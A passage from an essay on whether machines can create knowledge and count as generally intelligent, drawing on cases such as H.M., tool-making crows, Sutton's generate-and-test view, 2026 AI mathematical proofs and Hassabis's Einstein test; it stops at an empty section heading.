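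His case doesn't settle whether a general intelligence must be able to discover something new to the world. A mathematician with the same injury might find a new short proof and write it down, but longer research would be very difficult. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student with damage to both hippocampi who had a verbal IQ of 116 and normal language, but had to give up his doctorate because of his memory.

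It seems more accurate to say that H.M.'s general intelligence was reduced than that he had none. He couldn't have learned a new job that depended on remembering facts, or followed a court case from one day to the next, so he could handle a narrower range of problems than before. But he could still reason about almost any subject, provided that the problem fitted into a few minutes or drew on what he already knew. People who think general intelligence requires handling an open range of problems *over time* will say that he no longer had it, and they will have to accept that a high IQ and good conversation aren't enough.

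### Crows and chimpanzees

Some animals also make new things, which bears on whether creation is sufficient for general intelligence. In 2002 researchers at Oxford reported that Betty, a New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She did it again in most later trials. Very few children under five think of making a hook when given the same problem. Biologists later found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs too, so Betty's behaviour may have been more inherited than people first thought. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight of these crows short sticks and tubes, none long enough to reach some food. Four fitted pieces together to make a longer tool, though no one had shown them how.

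If that counts as knowledge new to the learner, these crows meet the knowledge-creation condition in its weak reading. Hardly anyone would conclude that they have general intelligence, because they can solve so few kinds of problems. A four-year-old who can't make the hook can learn to tell stories, count, and ask why the crow wants the bucket. Making something new in one domain therefore isn't enough for general intelligence, even if it is necessary.

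Chimpanzees raise the same issue for self-questioning. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food in boxes and gave each animal a clue, such as a rattle from one of them. After the chimpanzee chose a box, it received a clue about another. The chimpanzees usually switched if the new clue was stronger and kept their first choice if it was weaker. They could also discount a clue that had turned out to be misleading. In one version, which Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes, the experimenter took a stone out of the rattling box, and the chimpanzees turned to a box that had seemed less promising.

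The chimpanzees seem to have kept track of why they had chosen the first box, which is more than replacing one belief with another. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) offered chimpanzees a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was under the cup they had picked. They took the safe reward more often when they hadn't been able to see where the food went.

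Human two-year-olds did less well on a related test in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, which compared them with dogs and pigs. One person always showed them the right place to find a reward, while another was right only half the time. When both people began to use a new signal, neither the children nor the animals trusted the reliable person more. This suggests that a child can look for hidden causes before she can reliably judge her sources of information. It doesn't show that chimpanzees are better than two-year-olds at questioning their beliefs, because the task was different from the one with the boxes.

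As far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has revised a framework. Schleihauf suggested to Scientific American that discussion sets people apart: "We give and ask for reasons." The human evidence fits this rather well. People in Wason's experiment missed an obvious test until someone suggested a way to find it, and most physics students need a teacher before they give up absolute simultaneity.

### Abilities that people don't use

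Defenders of the two conditions can answer much of the evidence about people by arguing that the conditions concern a capacity, and that people often have capacities they don't exercise. A sleeping pianist, for example, still has the ability to play the piano.

This is a good reply, but "can" has more than one meaning. Aristotle distinguished a person who has learned grammar but isn't using it from a person who could learn it. The sleeping pianist already has the ability to play, while a newborn baby could only learn to. Most people who fail Wason's problem seem close to having the ability to solve it, since they succeed after a short lesson about shapes. The people who couldn't imagine an objection to their theory of crime may need years of education. Deutsch's prehistoric adults were even further away, since on his account they had at most a potential they would never use.

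More people meet the conditions if we allow them more help, but it then becomes harder to use the conditions to rule out a machine, which might also improve with more training. Anyone who judges machines by what they do now, without prompts, has to judge people the same way, and 63% of the people in Branchini's unaided group failed by that standard.

The reply can also become impossible to refute, because whenever someone fails, a defender can say that the right teacher or motive would have made the difference. To avoid this, defenders need to say in advance how much help is allowed, for example plenty of time, a good reason to care, and general advice that doesn't contain the answer. Even with the advice about opposites, 13 of Branchini and colleagues' 60 participants didn't find the rule, though one failure on a puzzle proves little. But suppose researchers followed people like these through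 many different problems, and found some who managed ordinary life well but never tested a guess that might be wrong, whatever the advice. Those people would be counterexamples to the claim that general intelligence requires being able to test one's own guesses.

Deutsch would probably distrust such a test. He expects that any testing during an AGI's creation could be counterproductive or even immoral, as he thinks it can be in human education, and he calls the idea of a school test in disobedience paradoxical. But he also agrees with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one. If people can recognise thinking without a formal test, then knowing someone for a long time could also give us evidence that they lack an ability.

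Brain injuries provide the strongest evidence, because poor teaching can't explain a deficit like H.M.'s. For self-questioning, the closest case to a counterexample may be a 1963 study by the psychologist Brenda Milner, who gave a card-sorting test to patients who had lost part of their frontal lobes. Many of them kept sorting by the old rule long after the examiner had changed it, although their intelligence scores were mostly normal. But they had trouble dropping one rule in one task, and a counterexample to the weak reading would have to be someone who couldn't drop *any* mistaken belief and could still cope with a wide range of problems. It's hard to see how there could be such a person, since she would go on believing her keys were in her coat pocket even after finding it empty.

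## Does generating and testing candidates count as creating knowledge?

The students in Wason's experiment easily thought of sets of three numbers, but most of the sets they tried couldn't expose their mistake. The computer scientist Richard Sutton sees a related weakness in some AI systems, which produce new ideas but can't tell which are good. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards.

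In his talk "AI Creativity and Discovery", released in May 2026, Richard Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system generates different options, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Sutton finds this process in evolution, planning and the scientific method, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. It closely resembles Popper's conjecture and criticism, except that the options don't have to be explanations. If this process is enough to create knowledge, a machine could meet the knowledge-creation condition without understanding anything.

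### What a model that only imitates is missing

Sutton criticizes models that learn only to produce outputs resembling their examples. He compares them to the research paper in an old joke, whose good parts aren't new and whose new parts aren't good. When such a model writes something good, the quality usually comes from its source material. When it departs from that material, it has no way to distinguish good departures from bad ones, so it loses valuable new ideas along with the rest.

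Someone outside the system can evaluate the candidates, such as a user who picks the best of four generated images. The system can also test them against a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Sutton says that systems with this kind of feedback are capable of "true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof, and Claude Code, which writes and runs programs.

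Some arithmetic shows how much a checker can add. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. If you take a single answer and trust it, you have a 0.1% chance of being right. But if you can check every answer, you only need one good attempt among *n*, and the chance of getting one is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, the model and checker together solve the problem about 95% of the time, even though the model is no better than before.

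The checker has to be very accurate, though. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, so an accepted answer is still probably wrong.

Sutton's joke understates what imitation can do. A program that has learned addition from examples can correctly add two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has added before. AlphaFold, which Sutton lists as a discoverer, is a more serious case. Engineers trained it mainly on protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and it predicts the structures of other proteins without testing them in a laboratory. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, but it learned to do that from examples too. Sutton's argument is stronger for ideas that are far from anything in the examples, where the old patterns give little guidance.

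Few leading models still learn only by imitation. After a model has learned to predict text, engineers usually have it attempt problems with checkable answers and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model can also reread its own draft and find a mistake. Sutton limits his criticism to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their output as they run, so it applies to few of the best systems of 2026.

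### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar theory of human creativity in 1960, which he called **blind variation and selective retention**. The process needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. A variation can be blind without being random. For example, a radar beam sweeps the sky in a fixed order, but Campbell would call the sweep blind because its direction doesn't depend on where the aircraft is.

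People's guesses often don't seem blind. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, starts with the joints. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues, following Campbell, that such expectations come from earlier trial and error, whose results the plumber or the plumber's teachers remembered.

A machine that finds long proofs must already favour promising steps when it starts searching. If a proof has 1,000 steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them. A model trained on checkable problems favours promising steps partly because earlier successes changed its weights. Much of the knowledge is therefore in the generator before the search begins.

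The difficulty is that almost any clever guess can now count as blind variation, provided that somebody guessed blindly long ago. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton blames the long dispute over Campbell's theory on a failure to define its terms. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by three quantities, which run from 0 to 1:

- *p* is the probability of coming up with the idea at the start.
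- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness.

He then defines the idea's creativity as

*c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)*

Using a standard formula on a standard problem has *p*, *u* and *v* all equal to 1, so its creativity is zero. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. We can use that for *p*, set *u* to 1 because the move helped to win the game, and set *v* to 0 because nobody knew beforehand that it was good. Its creativity is then 0.9999. A random silly move would be just as improbable, but its *u* would be near zero and so would its creativity. The creativity formula also shows why Sutton cares about evaluation, since highly creative ideas have a low *v* and have to be tested to find out whether they are any good.

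Gabora (2013) thinks the whole theory is wrong about human creativity. When an artist like Picasso makes sketches for a painting, each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next. Because the sketches aren't judged by the same criteria, the artist isn't selecting among them in Campbell's sense.

This objection is strong for painting but weaker for a problem whose test is fixed in advance, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to end in the same statement whatever happens along the way. But mathematicians don't always work on fixed problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes research as guessing at lemmas, trying to prove them to find out why they're wrong, and "carving out the right definitions", which sounds closer to how Picasso painted.

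### What people and machines contributed in 2026

Machines made several famous discoveries in the second half of 2026. People contributed something to all of them, though in very different amounts.

| Result | What people supplied | What the machine supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK (July) | The scheme to attack, and one researcher working with the model | The attack |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (September) | The question, the general approach, direction of the agents, the proof-checking language | The proof and its checkable version |
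| Local smoothing (October) | The conjecture and the mathematics around it, the proof-checking language | The proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | The question, the line of attack, months of guidance, independent checks | Crucial ideas and much of the technical work |

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it would, for example, reduce an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had a strong incentive to find the flaw first, so this is good evidence that the model discovered something nobody had known.

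The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found the proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this took about 88 hours, and that putting the proof into Lean took another 17.

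Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, disputes OpenAI's account of how the work came about. But Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that both sides agree all of it built on an approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People therefore supplied the problem and the starting idea. The agents did much more than fill in details, since they turned that idea into a complete 166-page proof, which nobody had managed before.

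People sometimes helped much less. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. By 10 October three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, but 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. According to Anderson, a person now contributes only a link to the problem and perhaps some words of encouragement to this kind of work.

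Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room you need to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. But they had shown long before then that local smoothing implies Kakeya, so part of the proof's value came from their work.

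### A suggestion about repeated roots

The Riemann hypothesis took far more steering. Alpöge's proof is a descendant of one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, if we count each repeated root as many times as it repeats. If someone can build a polynomial that has a root repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then

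*N × m ≤ d*, so *N ≤ d/m*

For example, a polynomial of degree 12 with a triple root at each point can have at most four such points. The more times each root repeats, the lower the limit on the number of points. But ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root.

In Alpöge's account, the work led to a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the repetition. One of Claude's suggestions was to make the chain about √*X* links long for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in this part of the proof, so Claude can't simply have been carrying out his instructions.

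People also supplied the final test. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Lean's library of mathematics. The volunteers then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof.

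A checker like this can confirm that every step follows, but not that a valid step makes progress. Alpöge and Claude had to judge that as they went, so describing their work as machine guesses filtered by Lean leaves out much of it. Some of that judgment was Alpöge's, but the October results show that a model can make such judgments with far less guidance, at least on easier problems.

There are now too many spectacular results for them to be lucky exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This counts against the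 suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which need only one lucky hit.

All this knowledge is new to the world, so these systems meet the strong reading of the condition that requires only such novelty. It is less clear whether they have *transformed* a way of thinking, in Boden's sense. Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He calls these solutions "deeply creative", but in Boden's scheme they look like very good combinations of existing ideas.

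The Riemann proof might go further. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the problem partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. A new connection would count as combining, and a new type of mathematics might count as transforming. No one can say which the proof contains until someone understands it.

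### Whether these results explain anything

Many mathematicians share Deutsch's view that knowing *that* a statement is true falls short of knowing *why*.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives an example from his own work. The theorem he considers his second best was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. He thinks the definitions were the real innovation, and that he made his reputation by later using one of them to solve a famous problem.

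The mathematician Nestor Guillen likewise argues in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) that the value of mathematics lies in the understanding people gain while settling a question. Guillen draws on a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who pointed out that mathematicians also absorb each other's proofs and find new uses for them, which makes the next breakthroughs possible.

Some proofs explain more than others. You can prove that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes by checking all 49 cases, but you won't learn why it's true. You can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number by picturing each as a group of stones. If you arrange each group in pairs, one stone is left over, and the two leftover stones make another pair. This explains why the result holds for all odd numbers, including ones you haven't tried.

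A long computer proof could be of either kind, or a mixture, and nobody can tell which from its length. But there are reasons to think the machine proofs contain more than a list of cases. Sauer recognised an idea in two of them. Alpöge recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's results, and he dates the start of his own proof to 6 October, the day of OpenAI's big release. If his account is right, he took an idea from a machine's argument and used it on a much harder problem, which is close to what Deutsch calls reach.

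In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they will be able to do all sorts of new things with them. Mathematicians can only extract useful ideas from a proof that already contains them. So I think an explanation can exist before any human has it, and the usual complaint that a proof nobody has read can't be explanatory knowledge is wrong.

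It is harder to say whether the *machine* has the explanation. Guillen follows a paper by Gopnik and three co-authors in treating large models as a cultural technology, meaning one that lets people use information others have accumulated. On this view, a new idea in a model's output should make mathematicians proud, because it grew out of their shared work. Guillen found it validating that the blow-up proofs drew so much on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

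This explains well where the ideas came from, but human mathematicians also get most of their ideas from other people, and Sauer's trick had been available to all of them. A library gives people access to what others have learned, but recognizing that a trick from one book solves a problem in another is a further step.

### Changing the standard

Aaronson has lost patience with people who respond to each new AI success by naming something else that AI can't do. He calls this a "neverending shell game", in which they say nobody ever denied that AI could solve a Millennium problem, although they denied it themselves, and promise to reconsider when AI does the next thing they name.

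The complaint doesn't fit Bessis or Guillen very well. Bessis published his essay in April, months before the Navier–Stokes proof, and Thurston made the same point in 1994. Guillen wrote most of his essay in August, and opened it by asking what it would mean if a language model settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Neither adopted the standard to discount those results. The complaint does fit anyone who used to say that a machine would need real understanding to prove such theorems and now says that proving them requires none.

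In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) defends changing the standards for good research, arguing that setting them is part of a mathematician's job. Nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold after someone invented alchemy. He adds that a machine can't decide what matters to *us*.

That seems right about what mathematicians should reward, but it doesn't show that machines haven't created knowledge. People may decide that proofs are worth less now that they are easier to produce, but a machine will still have found proofs that no person had managed to find. And if machines can't decide what matters to us, that is because the decision is ours, and it would still be ours however intelligent they became.

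### Problems that somebody else chose

Deutsch also objects that a general intelligence must invent its own objectives. People chose the problems in all of these cases. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and OpenAI picked the Millennium problems from a list a mathematics institute published in 2000. Sutton's examples have the same limitation, because AlphaGo did not evaluate whether winning at Go was a worthwhile goal.

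But this doesn't show that the machines created no knowledge. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a discovery even though Pierre de Fermat had stated the theorem in the 1630s. The machines must also have set themselves smaller goals, since a long proof requires many intermediate results that nobody asked for. In these cases they haven't shown the ability Bessis values most, which is to see that there should be a theorem in some area before anyone has the words to state it. But requiring that ability would be a stronger condition than requiring the creation of knowledge, and many generally intelligent people have never shown it either.

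### Where there is no good test

Mathematics and code are unusually easy to check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams, by contrast, considers whether models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

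Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the gap, the discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence that machines can create knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they can do it on all kinds of tasks. Creating some knowledge isn't enough for general intelligence, since New Caledonian crows can make new tools and aren't considered generally intelligent.

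Ideas can be tested outside mathematics too, but often more slowly or less conclusively. A doctor can test a new drug, but a trial may take five years and give an uncertain answer. A historian can compare a theory with the documents, but many theories fit them. People also have trouble in these fields, and they cope by arguing about the evidence and sometimes about the test itself. A model can join these arguments, but engineers can't easily train it on millions of attempts, because no program can mark them. If it had a thousand ideas for improving schools, trying even one would take years, and people would still disagree about whether the schools had improved.

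## Can a machine produce a new theory, and would that settle the matter?

A new theory in physics is harder to assess than a proof because nobody can state its conclusion in advance, and whoever finds it may first have to work out what the problem is. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested getting around this by training a machine only on what people knew before an existing theory was discovered, then asking it to produce that theory.

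### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that matter curves space and time. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

Hassabis has described the test in several ways. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he put the cutoff at 1910. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses a version with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target. These are quite different tasks. A system with only the texts available in 1901 would have to give up absolute simultaneity, as Einstein did in 1905. By 1911, special relativity was in print, and so was Einstein's idea that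 someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces. It still took Einstein until November 1915 to combine these ideas into general relativity.

Hassabis also asks whether a system like AlphaGo, which found a great new strategy in Go, could invent a game as elegant as Go. He is more cautious in the conversation with Manyika than he was in New Delhi. He would want several such inventions before he considered a system a candidate for AGI, and then an exhaustive search for its weak points. His standard is high because he defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. He argues that the brain is our only proof that general intelligence is possible, so we can't be sure a machine is fully general until it matches everything we know brains can do.

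He said that current systems would "clearly" fail, but this was his judgment, not an experimental result. By June he still held much the same opinion. He wants a new concept that doesn't just extrapolate from what people know, according to *the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether AI can produce transformative science, based on whether it can rediscover known breakthroughs.

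### How to mark the answer

General relativity is a good choice of target because it makes a prediction that people could have checked in 1911. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and it turned slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In Einstein's theory the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

*6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this gives about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 seconds of arc, or about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had measured the same figure decades earlier.

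But a system could get this number without finding anything like relativity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016, rather than Newton's 2. If the power is 2 + *δ*, a nearly circular orbit turns by about *πδ* radians per orbit, and Hall had chosen *δ* to make this 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. His law fitted Mercury as well as Einstein's theory later did, but it didn't explain the exponent, and the moon's motion soon ruled it out. So the examiners would have to judge the explanation as well as the number, without rejecting a good theory because it didn't look like Einstein's.

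### A model that stopped reading in 1900

Several teams have trained language models only on old texts. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the science writer Philip Ball described some of these attempts in *Nature* in 2026 and concluded that AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

The independent researcher Michael Hla made the most direct attempt. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on texts from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He then gave it descriptions of puzzling observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't make them fly out faster, which is hard to explain if light is only a wave. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained further, using reinforcement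 learning, to reason about why nineteenth-century physics failed to explain the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies, and radioactive decay.

The model mostly failed. Its sentences sounded like physics, but it imitated old books more often than it connected observations. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the model could have picked up much of this answer from its training text.

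Hla had given the model a lot of help. In 1900 physics had many unsolved problems, and nobody knew which of them would overturn the old theories, but Hla knew and picked those. For general relativity he even supplied the thought experiment about the lift, one of the theory's main premises. Because of this help, a success would have shown less than Einstein's did, and the failure counts more heavily against the model.

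### Later knowledge in old books

Anyone who runs the test has to exclude everything written after the cutoff, which is difficult because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern preface. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of Hla's base model "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla trained a cleaner version without it.

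Even a little contamination could matter. The standard GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If one token in 10,000 came from misdated books, the training data would contain 2.2 million such tokens, about as many as forty copies of a short popular book on relativity.

The independent computer scientist Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a larger model, called talkie, on English texts from before 1931. Zhang reports that it could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s. In their report, which Willison quotes, they list Hassabis's question about general relativity among their aims for future research. Talkie couldn't be used for that test, because people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1930. It would have to be tested on a later discovery.

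Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compiled 2,344 historical events to test what their model knows and whether it knows anything it shouldn't. They also limited its training in following instructions to vocabulary from the old documents, since modern examples could introduce modern ideas. The event test is sensible, but it might miss a stray page about curved space in the training data, even if it shows that the model knows nothing about the First World War.

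| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens (standard version) |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

### Small models and frontier models

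All these models are small by current standards. The parameters in the table are the models' weights, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for the standard GPT-1900 and 2 × 10²² for talkie. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, or roughly 700 times as many as GPT-1900. *Introducing talkie* says that talkie is the largest model of its kind that its makers know of, and that their next step is a model at the level of GPT-3.

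The smallest models have trouble with much easier things than relativity. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reproduces a passage by GPT-1914 about photography, in which the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". A model that makes this kind of mistake won't revise our concept of time, but plenty of generally intelligent people won't either. The mistake also tells us little about what a better model could do with the same books.

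Frontier models are much better at physics than GPT-1900. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 physics test answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong, and found only 12 real physics errors. Most of the rest came from problems with the tests. Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, but after the researchers corrected the questions, scores rose as high as 94%. These results show that GPT-1900 is a poor substitute for a frontier model, though not that a frontier model could have found relativity, since the tests cover known physics.

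The old-text models were also trained on the wrong texts. *GPT-1905* was trained on English books and newspapers, while Einstein read mainly German, and much of the physics he needed was in German, French or Dutch. In 1898 the mathematician Henri Poincaré published an essay in French arguing that we have no direct intuition of whether two distant events happen at the same time. A model with a cutoff of 1901 could in principle have had that essay in its training data, but one trained only on English probably wouldn't have.

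That essay is also a problem for Huxiu's commentary, which argues that no model could pass the 1901 test because a model's sense of what is reasonable comes from old texts that take absolute time for granted. Some of the old texts didn't take it for granted, and Einstein got his suspicion of such concepts partly from reading Hume and Mach, who both published before 1901.

So far, only weak models have been trained on data that leaves out the theory they are asked to produce. Engineers could train a frontier-sized model only on old texts, but there may not be enough old text to make it as capable as a modern model. Until someone tries, the failures are good evidence about what small models can do, but weak evidence about large ones.

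### Zahavy's argument about the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that larger language models would fail too. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and compares these with experience again. Zahavy distinguishes three types of reasoning:

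- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. If all unsupported bodies fall and this apple is unsupported, it will fall.
- **Induction** infers the rule from many cases, as when someone watches a thousand apples fall.
- **Abduction** produces a new hypothesis that would explain what we see, such as that the earth attracts the apple.

Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises. But Einstein first had to find those premises. He couldn't have deduced them, because they were the starting point, and he had too little data to find them by induction. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a system that can simulate the physical world, much as Einstein imagined what would happen in the falling lift.

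The first part of this argument seems right. Mercury's extra 43 seconds of arc were almost the only observation that counted clearly against Newton's theory of gravity, and Hall's exponent accounted for them. But the second part needs more support. Doctors use abduction whenever they suspect measles from a rash and a fever, and language models can do that too. Zahavy must therefore mean only *new* hypotheses. Einstein's premises came from neither deduction nor induction, but that doesn't show which machines could have produced them. A language model doesn't have to form its hypotheses by the procedure engineers used to train it.

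An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues supports Zahavy more directly. They gave a specialised AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. The force between two bodies is

*F = Gm₁m₂/r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. One formula covers every planet in every system, but the model came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. It had learned something about the orbits without finding what they had in common. This shows that a model can learn from a lot of data and still miss a simple law behind it. It is weaker evidence about a language model that can write down a formula, test it on a second system and notice that it fails.

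Zhang reports that Mullainathan credited an AI with a real conceptual advance in refuting an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because it had introduced some small new abstractions. But Mullainathan thinks that the AI, unlike Einstein, was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

### Why Deutsch would ask for the story

Testing a machine on an unsolved problem avoids the difficulty with old books, because nobody has written the answer yet. Deutsch and Altman agreed on such a test in September 2025. The Decoder reports that a future model, GPT-8, would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution.

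Physicists have wanted a theory of quantum gravity for about a century. General relativity describes gravity as the shape of space and time, while quantum mechanics describes matter in terms of quantities that don't all have exact values at once. When physicists apply the usual quantum methods to gravity, some calculations give infinite answers.

The solution alone wouldn't be enough for Deutsch, because he thinks choosing motivations matters more in human thought than turning them into actions, as a chatbot turns a prompt into an output. Suppose OpenAI had chosen quantum gravity, told a million copies of GPT-8 to try every known approach, and kept the one that worked. The theory would be just as good, but OpenAI would have chosen the problem. GPT-8 would have chosen it if it had noticed a conflict between two theories while working on something else, been bothered by the conflict, and dropped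 its other work.

An account of motives is easy to fake, though. A language model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a moving one about quantum gravity, whether or not it was true. People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own choices. Better evidence would be a record, made at the time, of which problems the system considered, which it abandoned, and what made it change course. Engineers could check such a record by giving the same system different starting material and seeing whether its choice of problem changed in a sensible way.

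Requiring even an honest account of why a system chose a problem might be too strict a test. A doctoral student who brilliantly solves a problem her supervisor gave her can't say much about why she chose it. Nobody would doubt her general intelligence, because she has chosen many other things in her life. So Deutsch can reasonably treat such an account as evidence that a system chooses its own problems, but the lack of one for a single discovery proves very little.

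### The quantum gravity paper of November 2026

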